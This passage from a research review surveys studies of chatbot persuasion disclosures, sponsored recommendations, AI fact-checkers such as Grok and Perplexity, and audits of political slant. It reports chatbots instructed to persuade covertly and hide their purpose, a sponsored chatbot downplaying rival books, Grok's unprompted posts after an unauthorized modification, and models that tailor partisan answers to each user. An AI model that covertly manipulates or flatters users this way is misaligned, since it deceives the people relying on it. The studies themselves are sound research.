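Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the intent disclosure told people something about the chatbot's purpose that they did not already know. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this, and the rise in people's awareness of being persuaded supports it. But by the end of the conversation, the control group's awareness was already above the middle of the scale. Many of them had evidently worked out that the chatbot was meant to influence them, yet it still moved the group by 12.6 points.

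People who saw the disclosure may have resisted more because they read it before the first message, which gave them time to think of objections. Or they may have reacted to learning that someone had told the chatbot to hide its goal, which they couldn't have worked out alone. The card combined the goal, the method and the order to hide the goal, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

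The instruction to conceal may have caused much of the damage, since knowing the chatbot's goal made little difference in the conversations about conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*. But the two settings also differ in other ways. For example, a campaign has an interest in the outcome, which someone correcting a conspiracy theory may not seem to have.

A campaign that let its chatbot admit its purpose would have no secrecy to disclose, so it might lose less than half of its influence. Researchers could test this by removing the sentence and instructions about concealment from the card they show some participants.

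The effect in everyday use could be larger or smaller. Of the 1,025 people who reached one of the two cards, only 15 left before the conversation began, but they were in a paid study that required at least two rounds of chat. Outside a study, some people would close the window when they read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, before it could persuade them. Others would see the same notice every day and stop reading it. Even in a single session, only 79% of those who saw the intent disclosure recalled it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in.

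### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Many chatbots already carry a notice about their reliability, but it doesn't disclose a sponsor or purpose. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, by Emily Spearing and colleagues, tested such notices alongside stronger ones. Participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had generated the article's arguments and, for the second experiment, had also invented experts and statistics.

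Before the article, some participants read a passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and make things up. The longer passage in the second experiment also mentioned political bias and malicious users. Afterwards, participants rated statements about trust, such as "I trust AI-generated content", and separate statements about whether they believed lower taxes on companies would benefit society.

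The passage lowered trust in both experiments. Its effect on beliefs about tax cuts was negligible in the first and 0.25 standard deviations in the second, just short of significance (p = 0.07). The second effect was as large as that of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure, but Spearing and colleagues had only about 100 people in each group, compared with about 500 in the British study. The second experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so the results are weak evidence that trust can fall while influence stays the same.

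A short disclaimer after the article, copied from ChatGPT ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."), had no significant effect on trust or beliefs. In the second experiment, the article influenced participants less when it was followed by a correction saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading. Only the passage and the correction together brought participants' views back to about the level of people who had never read the misleading arguments. Readers who have learned to distrust AI in general may still not know which of its claims to reject.

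### Sponsored recommendations

A commercial sponsor's purpose is obvious, and most people have seen a "Sponsored" label before. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, measured which books people chose with and without that label. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books in each set of results as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

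Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used one of four versions of a chatbot running on one of five leading models. One version only listed sponsored books first. The other three were told to steer people toward those books. Of these three, one came with the warning and labels, and another was told to hide the persuasion.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. They then learned which books the researchers had sponsored and could change their decision. The detection score in the table is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

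| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Fall in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about 5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about 5 points |

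The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since the published standard errors imply that the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. Persuasion had added about 34 points over listing sponsored books first, so the warning and labels might have removed anywhere from none of that effect to more than a third of it. A proportional loss like the one after DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning would fall within that range. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labelled version in February 2026 and the unlabelled one in January, so random assignment does not fully rule out other differences between the two groups.

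Still, more than half of the people who had seen both a warning and labels chose a promoted book. One likely reason is that the labels drew attention to the chatbot's praise for sponsored books and not to its treatment of the others, which it described flatly or with caveats. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot played down the others more, although the study did not vary this tactic experimentally. Users can't tell from a "Sponsored" label on one novel that the chatbot has a reason to sound lukewarm about the next. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, by contrast, could read the instructions behind every message.

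The stakes also differed, since a reader who wants a good thriller loses little by accepting a sponsored one and may reasonably not care who paid for the suggestion. Someone who opposes a policy has more reason to resist a chatbot meant to change their mind. When participants learned the full truth about the promotion, about 5 in 100 gave up the book they had planned to keep, whether or not they had seen labels. They apparently learned something from the explanation that the labels did not convey.

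Trust was not one of the study's main outcomes. Participants rated their satisfaction, which was higher with every chatbot than with the search page. The earlier *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) also measured choices, in this case between two products, and found that a chatbot could shift participants' preferences without their noticing.

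### Advertising and trust in the answers

Research on advertisements inside chatbot answers has mostly measured attitudes. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) asked 48 people about such advertisements, and more than a third of their written comments concerned trust and objectivity, including fear of being swayed by ones they didn't notice. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asks people to compare answers that differ only in where an advertisement appears, with and without a "Sponsored" label. These comparisons can show which layout people prefer, but not whether they believe the answer or buy the product.

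Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a working chatbot. One group's chatbot had no advertisements, another's wove unlabelled product recommendations into its answers, and a third's did the same but with a notice disclosing the advertising. People rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the answers without any. People given the notice found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, though about half of them still noticed no advertisements.

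Tang and colleagues measured trust but not purchases, while Salvi and colleagues measured choices but not trust. Together, their results might suggest that labels damage trust more than they change behaviour, but the studies used different chatbots, notices and tasks. An experiment that asked the same people whether they trusted a labelled recommendation and then let them choose would test this better.

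OpenAI has tested advertisements on a far larger scale. It introduced them in February 2026 for American adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, and has since expanded to other countries. The advertisements appear in a separate box, originally labelled "Sponsored". OpenAI had changed the label to "Ad" by late June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026). OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisers have no influence on the answers. If that is true, ChatGPT is closer to the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first than to the one that argued for them.

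In March, OpenAI reported that advertisements in ChatGPT had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it didn't publish the figures or explain what it had measured. The company has an interest in that result. Users who disliked the advertisements could also leave or pay for a plan without them, so later measurements might exclude the least trusting people. OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of conversations about politics. The result is therefore weak evidence of how users would react if they suspected a sponsor of shaping ChatGPT's political answers.

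## Fact-checks from chatbots with a political reputation

Few chatbots have as clear a political reputation as Grok. Its owner, Elon Musk, has backed Trump, and his company xAI designed it not to be "woke". Grok answers questions in public on X, the social network Musk owns, where users tag it beneath a post to ask whether the post is true. Perplexity, an AI search company without a comparable political reputation, has run a similar bot there. Researchers can therefore see which bot people ask when both are available, and test how people respond to the same kind of answer under each name.

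Users also have a particular reason to suspect interference with Grok. In 2025 it posted unprompted about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk had made unfounded claims, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". In an AFP story in The Sun Malaysia, Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, expressed concern about how Grok handled sensitive requests "after receiving instructions to provide pre-authorized answers". Unlike a chief executive's donation, the episode suggested that someone at the company could change what Grok told the public. Only audits can settle the separate question of whether Grok's answers lean right overall.

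### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests in their first public version, from February 2026. According to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, the total is 1,555,275 in a September revision, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*. That is more than 6,000 requests a day, mostly about politics, economics and current events. In the February version, fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots.

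People have kept asking Grok to check facts. Wack and Warren collected a 10% random sample of replies to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". The sample had 47,899 messages, which implies that Grok alone received about 8,000 such messages a day. Musk encouraged the habit in March 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East, when he told people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

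Wack and Warren used a language model to classify these messages, and it labeled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Someone who writes "@grok is this true?" as a joke or to mock a politician is not relying on the reply, so the totals overstate how many people wanted an answer.

In a thread about the February version, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. If X had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, Republicans would make up about 61% of the partisans asking Grok, and Democrats about 54% of those asking Perplexity. Many people in both parties therefore use the bot that the other party prefers.

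Because the gaps run in opposite directions, one party's greater interest in fact-checks can't explain both. But the data don't show that anyone chose a bot because of its politics. Grok is X's own product, and Republicans who like Musk may have heard more about it. Perplexity's users may differ in age, education or interest in technology, all of which are related to party.

Republicans who ask Grok for a fact-check hoping it will favor their side will often be disappointed. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. These results don't show whether Grok is biased, because the posts people question are not a random sample of what each party writes.

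### Would another bot have given a different answer?

In the February version, the two bots' ratings matched on 52.6% of the posts that both checked. On another 13.6%, or about one post in seven, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false.

Most of the remaining mismatches presumably involved a mixed or uncertain verdict from at least one bot. Leaving those posts out gives a more favourable picture:

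highest possible agreement on clear verdicts = 52.6 / (52.6 + 13.6) = 79%

The true figure is lower if some of the matches were cases where both bots were unsure. Wack and Warren found similar agreement in 2026 when they gave 600 of Grok's cases to one of Perplexity's models. Where that model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The bots may disagree for reasons other than political bias, such as finding different articles or answering at different times while a story is still developing.

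Human fact-checkers also disagree with one another. For the September revision, three professionals rated 188 posts, and their verdicts matched each other's 59.3% of the time. Verdicts from Grok-3, a 2025 xAI model, matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. With so few posts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The results in the February version were less favourable to the bots. On 100 posts, Grok's public answers matched fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The newer Grok-4 model also reached 64% when the researchers queried it directly instead of using its replies on X.

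These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the professionals gave different ratings about two times in five. On posts this difficult, a user who dislikes Grok's verdict can't easily tell whether it reflects bias or a defensible judgment.

Users also get little material for checking Grok's answers. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% mentioned only unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. Without a named source or link, a reader has little to judge the answer by besides its argument and Grok's reputation.

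### Responses to Grok's name

Renault and colleagues also tested the bots' fact-checks in an experiment with 1,592 American adults. On average, the fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when participants knew which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's, though not to Perplexity's.

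The contrast suggests that people were reacting to Grok in particular and not to AI fact-checking in general. Trust in Grok was also highly polarised, according to Rand. The finding resembles the loss of persuasion after DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings, but Renault and colleagues only had to name the chatbot, without explaining that it might be biased. At least some people therefore already had views about Grok that affected how they treated its answers.

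Democrats and Republicans may respond differently to learning that Grok wrote a fact-check because Democrats discount it, Republicans give it extra weight, or both. DiGiuseppe and Robison could detect discounting but not extra weight, because their partisan warnings all alleged bias against the reader's own party.

### Bots that use left- or right-leaning sources

A bot can also seem political because of the sources it cites. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two fact-checking bots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to convey left-leaning principles, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and was instructed to convey right-leaning principles. Both began with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and were instructed to use at least three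 sources, including an independent fact-checker such as Snopes where possible.

The researchers showed participants examples of the outlets each bot used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but did not tell them that the bots were liberal or conservative. During the conversation, citations to left-leaning outlets appeared in blue and those to right-leaning outlets in red. Most participants correctly worked out which way each bot leaned.

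Each of the 705 American participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were false, and the set was balanced between headlines that would help Democrats and ones that would help Republicans. Participants then asked a bot about each headline, for as many rounds as they liked, and rated the headline again. In the first study, 412 people used one bot for four headlines and the other for the remaining four, in random order. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight.

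The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Bot assigned | Bot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction among both liberals and conservatives. He and colleagues found that bots sharing a participant's politics raised trust in true headlines only a tiny bit more than bots that did not. If you picked one change in trust at random from each group, the one from the matching bot would be larger 11 percentage points more often than smaller. For false headlines, the bot's perceived politics made no detectable difference.

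Participants may have changed their ratings partly because they thought the researchers expected them to, and no control group rated the headlines twice without using a bot. This could have inflated all the changes in the table, but it is less likely to have hidden a large difference between the two bots, since the same people used both.

### When political distance mattered

Politics did matter in one narrow case, when a politically distant bot confirmed a true headline that was also distant from the user's politics. To measure distance, He and colleagues placed participants, bots and headlines on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A participant's distance from a bot was the gap between their own position and where they thought the bot stood. The researchers measured distance from a headline similarly, using ratings by a separate group of 356 people.

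For true headlines in the first study, their statistical model estimates that

effect of one more point of distance from the bot = 0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

When the headline is two points away, the two terms nearly cancel, so the bot's distance makes almost no difference. When the headline is four points away, each extra point of distance from the bot reduces the rise in trust by about 0.1. A bot that seems four points away instead of one would then raise trust by about 0.3 points less, which is a third of the average rise after a correct "True" verdict.

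This is a sensible way to treat a source that might be biased. Suppose a conservative asks a bot that cites The Guardian and MSNBC about a headline that makes Democrats look good, and the bot confirms it. A bot that favoured Democrats might confirm that headline even if it were false, so the confirmation is weaker evidence. Bias toward Democrats can't explain why the same bot would confirm a headline that helps Republicans.

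But the same reasoning should make a conservative wary when a left-leaning bot rejects a false headline that helps Republicans, and participants showed no sign of this. In a more detailed comparison by He and colleagues, trust in distant headlines rose significantly more after a check by a bot that seemed moderately distant than by one that seemed very distant. Bots that seemed close to the participant did not differ significantly from either. People may have been responding to how extreme a bot seemed as much as to which side it was on.

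Another reason for caution is that participants rated the bots' politics only after using them. Someone who disliked a verdict may therefore have decided that the bot was more biased. In that case, resistance to the verdict would have caused the perceived distance, not the reverse. The comparison based on the bots' designed lean, which showed the tiny difference, avoids this problem.

The second study could not properly test the pattern, because most participants chose a bot on their own side.

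### Following wrong and inconclusive verdicts

Participants relied on the bots even when the verdicts were wrong. When a bot wrongly rated a true headline "False", trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the bot correctly rated it "True". The bots' politics did not cause this over-reliance, since it occurred with bots whose lean had little effect on how people responded.

People were somewhat less swayed when a bot labeled a false headline "True". Their trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.27 in the second, much less than after a correct "True" verdict. They may have relied on what they already knew. But false headlines that a bot labels "True" are probably more plausible than average, so people may have trusted them more to begin with, leaving less room for an increase.

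Judging from the published test statistics, the bots gave roughly 400 wrong verdicts in 5,640 checks, so the estimates for wrong verdicts are less precise than those for correct ones. The rise of 0.27 is based on about 80 cases and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers also did not assign wrong verdicts at random. A true headline that a bot labels false may be unusually strange, and people might doubt it on a second look even without the bot's verdict.

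"Unverifiable" verdicts usually lowered trust, even in true headlines. In the first study, trust in a true headline fell by 0.63 points when the bot could not verify it, about two thirds as much as when the bot wrongly rejected it. In the second study, trust in true headlines rose slightly after an "unverifiable" verdict. Not all of these changes were significant. Some participants seem to have treated a lack of confirmation as weak evidence that the headline was false.

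An earlier experiment found a different response to uncertainty. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people screenshots of fact-checks from ChatGPT. As in the newer study, people believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, but they believed dubious headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them. A formal verdict of "Unverifiable" may be a stronger warning than a chatbot's admission that it does not know.

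DeVerna and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones overall. According to He and colleagues, their own results differed partly because the older ChatGPT was less accurate, labelling only 15% of true headlines as true. Their own bots could search the web, and correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the bot and the study. People in both experiments followed the verdicts, so the benefit depended largely on how often the bot was right.

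### Why a famous name might matter more

Renault and colleagues found a party split over Grok, while He and colleagues found that a bot's politics hardly mattered. The most likely explanation is that the participants knew different things about the bots. Grok's owner has well-known political goals and can change its instructions. People can learn from a list of news outlets where a bot gets its information, but not that anyone wants to use the bot to influence them. A conservative can dislike MSNBC and still think that a bot searching its website will report what it finds.

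The cue in He and colleagues' study was also fairly weak. Participants rated the bot designed for the other side as politically further from themselves than the bot designed for their own side, but the two sets of ratings overlapped considerably. Someone who thought both bots were moderate had no political reason to treat them differently, but many Americans would find it harder to see Musk as moderate.

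Evidence in the answers may also have reduced the effect of the bots' politics. Participants could read summaries of the cited articles and ask follow-up questions, and the bots usually cited independent fact-checkers alongside partisan outlets. He and colleagues suggest that people who can easily examine an answer may depend less on first impressions of its source. Grok's replies on X often don't name a source, so its reputation could matter more there.

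But independent fact-checkers have political reputations too. After correct verdicts in the second study, conservatives trusted true headlines somewhat less than liberals did. He and colleagues think this may be partly because many conservatives distrust sites such as Snopes. Adding a neutral source to a partisan bot may not reassure someone who considers that source partisan too.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, fact-checks changed beliefs on average, so political suspicion did not make people ignore them. The studies also measured politics differently. Renault and colleagues compared how supporters of two parties responded to a named model, whereas He and colleagues mainly estimated the effect of each additional point of perceived political distance. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving participants identical fact-checks attributed to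 "Grok", "Perplexity" or an unnamed bot, and showing sources to only some participants.

### Choosing which bot to ask

People can respond to a bot's politics by discounting its answer or by asking another bot instead. In He and colleagues' second study, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

The two bots differed on the menu only in their example outlets, so liberals and conservatives must have judged those outlets differently. They may have wanted a bot that took their side, but some people may instead have picked the outlets they considered more accurate. That could explain why so many moderates and more than a third of conservatives preferred the bot that used The Guardian to the one that used Breitbart. The menu also had no neutral option, which many of them might have chosen.

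A bot's total influence on a group depends on both kinds of response:

influence on a group = share who ask the bot × average change in belief among those who ask

Even if the left-leaning bot's answers were equally persuasive to everyone, its influence would be 60% lower on conservatives than on liberals, because 35.8% of conservatives chose it, compared with 88.8% of liberals. By comparison, DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. On X, the 59% gap in Grok use would make its influence 37% lower on Democrats than on Republicans, again assuming its answers were equally persuasive to both. Perplexity's influence would be 14% lower on Republicans than on Democrats.

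The evidence that people choose bots along party lines is stronger than the evidence that they discount answers for political reasons, though these percentages come from different settings and are only a rough guide. People chose along party lines both in real requests on X and in a controlled choice, where the effect was large. They discounted answers when they saw an explicit warning or Grok's name, but hardly did so when they had to infer a bot's lean from its sources.

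The causal evidence is stronger for people discounting a chatbot's answers than for people no longer using it, because DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned their warnings at random. No comparable experiment has changed a chatbot's political reputation and then recorded whether people still ask it questions. Some people left ChatGPT in response to news of its maker's Pentagon contract, but many left in protest rather than because they doubted its answers.

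Whether people choose a bot also depends on the alternatives. On X, the main one is Community Notes, where users write corrections and rate each other's. Wack and Warren found that X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about. Indicator's *Grok is this true* (2026) describes a working paper's finding that participation in Community Notes fell relative to its earlier trend after Grok's launch. If people replace notes with Grok, those who distrust Musk will have fewer alternatives on X.

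Experiments that assign everyone a chatbot miss such avoidance, and they may also overstate how much people discount chatbots' answers in everyday life. In an experiment, a Democrat who thinks Grok repeats Musk's views has to read its answer and may well dismiss it. On X, that person can use Perplexity instead or not ask at all, and the Democrats who do ask Grok are probably those who mind its politics least.

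## Whether perceived slant matches measured slant

A Democrat who avoids Grok because of Musk, or a Republican who discounts ChatGPT because of Altman, benefits from doing so only if the answers lean the way they suspect. Researchers measure slant in two main ways. Some show answers to ordinary people and ask which side each one favours. Others use trained coders, or increasingly other language models, to score the answers against written instructions.

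Ordinary readers can report what a user would notice, but they may miss what an answer leaves out or mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. Judges can compare thousands of answers that no single user would see side by side, but someone has to tell them what counts as neutral, and they may find slant that no reader perceives.

### How readers rate unnamed answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers and judge their slant, which produced 180,126 judgments. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the answers carried no model names, so people could react only to the text.

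Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models seemed the most left-leaning, and those of Musk's xAI came second among both Democrats and Republicans. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

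The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is good evidence that readers were responding to something in the text. If people called an answer slanted whenever they disagreed with it, Democrats would have found left-leaning answers neutral. The questions were also mostly about values, which made readers less likely to mistake a fact for bias. For example, one answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba was that abolishing the death penalty promotes fairness. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated it as left-leaning. Most Americans know the arguments about the death penalty, but they would find it harder to spot what was missing from an answer about a state's Senate candidates.

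Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers found them less slanted and better. Republicans expressed modestly more interest in using the models, but the study did not measure whether they used them more. The readers' ratings suggest that cautious wording can make an answer seem balanced, regardless of which facts it includes.

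DiGiuseppe and Robison warned Republicans that ChatGPT leans left. The readers' judgments support that warning but contradict the one given to Democrats. Both parties discounted ChatGPT, so people evidently do this even when their suspicion is inaccurate.

### Scoring by judges

In 2026 The Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The table shows the Post's results, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, next to the readers' ratings from Harrison.

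| Company | Readers' rating of unnamed answers, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | 80% |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | 40% |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | 70% |
| Google | Close to neutral | 7% |

The two methods give similar results for OpenAI and Google but not for DeepSeek, perhaps because the Post tested a newer model. The Post's percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions, so small gaps mean little. For example, Anthropic's Claude, at 43%, would differ from Grok by one answer.

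The 80% figure for OpenAI also depended heavily on how the Post asked. The LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes an attempt to repeat the test. With the newspaper's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words and asked for a ninth-grade reading level, the results were similar. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any added instructions it fell to 34%. Thirty words leave little room for both sides, and the argument a model gives when it has room for only one still reveals a lean. But most users don't impose that limit, so they would see a less one-sided ChatGPT than the 80% figure suggests.

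Questionnaires restrict answers even more. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers told models to pretend to be an American voter and to support or oppose policies in a single word. Every model scored on the Democratic side of a scale built from 46 questions. But the scale captured only 32% of the variation in the answers, so a model's position on it is a weak predictor of how it would answer a particular question.

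Language models that score slant may also make the same errors as each other. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that models' ratings of slant frequently diverge from those of Americans. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found a similar gap when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.92 with each other, but at only 0.74 with those of a human coder who checked 700 classifications.

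### Different answers for different users

Most audits ask a model the same question without telling it anything about the person asking. Timoneda instead wrote scripts for users who differed only in their political views, and used them in 7,500 conversations with six models. In the conversations about abortion, the user first revealed a view over several messages, then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Judges scored answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted answers that presented both sides without endorsing either as taking no position.

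| Model | Answers taking no position | Average position, lowest to highest by user's politics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Rarely answered anyone but strong conservatives |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. The ranges for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are less certain than GPT-5.5's because they are based only on the minority of answers that took a position.

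An average score would hide most of this variation between users. If a model's answers score 8 with liberals and 2 with conservatives, they average 5, just like the answers of a model that always takes the middle position. Users can't discover the difference either, because it appears only when someone compares conversations with different people. For example, a conservative who gets a moderate answer from ChatGPT can't tell that a liberal got a more partisan one.

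Timoneda's users, however, were scripted and stated their opinions just before the question. The study also ran the closed models through the companies' programming interfaces, which lack some features of the consumer apps. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) avoids both problems. Its Princeton researchers recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races between 31 October and 3 November 2026. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

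Two language models rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory. ChatGPT never words an answer in exactly the same way twice, so the researchers subtracted the ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

If two answers without memory typically differ by 0.5 points, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, memory accounts for the extra 0.1. The study found an effect of about that size, 0.12 standard deviations. Answers with memory also moved toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations.

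The average shift is tiny, but some answers changed far more. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for, the answer without memory was rated 0, while the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Moving toward this user's party made the answer more neutral because the version without memory favoured the Democrats, so personalisation does not always make an answer more slanted.

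Users would have trouble noticing the typical shift. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and concluded that the slant came from what the answers emphasised. A shift toward a user's own views may make ChatGPT seem fairer, since people in an experiment described earlier considered an AI assistant that shared their views more objective than a neutral one. In Hall's late-summer study, though, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality.

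The Princeton results are preliminary, and people willing to install a researcher's browser extension may use ChatGPT differently from other people. The audit also recorded only what ChatGPT wrote, so it can't show whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

### Partisan sources under local names

An answer can also favour one side because of the websites it draws on. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested seven chatbots on subjects covered by 12 partisan sites that look like independent local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Two NewsGuard analysts report, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), that 81 of 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of these sites, and only one of those 81 mentioned that the source was partisan.

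Each chatbot answered 24 questions, and the rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 answers). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but most chatbots in between differed by only a few answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think the left-leaning sites' much more frequent posting may explain this difference better than any bias in the chatbots.

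NewsGuard chose questions that these sites had written about, so the chatbots would probably cite the sites less often when answering ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that the company sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

A test by the broadcaster NPR, which has no such product, found similar results with different sites. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT cited the sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 of ChatGPT's answers, about half, cited the network. When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT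 listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories on that site were about McCann, and NPR could not find out who ran it.

The operators of such sites can influence ChatGPT's answers without help from OpenAI. A user who knows about Altman's donations would learn nothing from them about the Kalamazoo Beacon. Checking the link might not help much either, because the page looks like local news.

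ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark was the only model it tested that tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. This tendency may benefit Meta, but Muse Spark's answers that cited social media were wrong about as often as its other answers.

### Grok and its owner

Grok is the best test of whether an owner's politics predict a chatbot's answers, because Musk has said what he wants from it. A 2023 audit found that Grok leaned left, and xAI promised to make it more neutral. Timoneda recounts that by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. Hall writes that Musk also pushed through hasty changes, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". These changes were in addition to the "unauthorized modification" that led to the posts about South Africa.

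Yet when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated their study in late summer 2025, readers who weren't told which model wrote each answer rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. A model can still lean left after moving to the right, and a change made for one controversial subject may not affect most others. At that time, people who assumed that Grok shared Musk's politics would have been wrong about many of its answers, whether they liked those politics or not.

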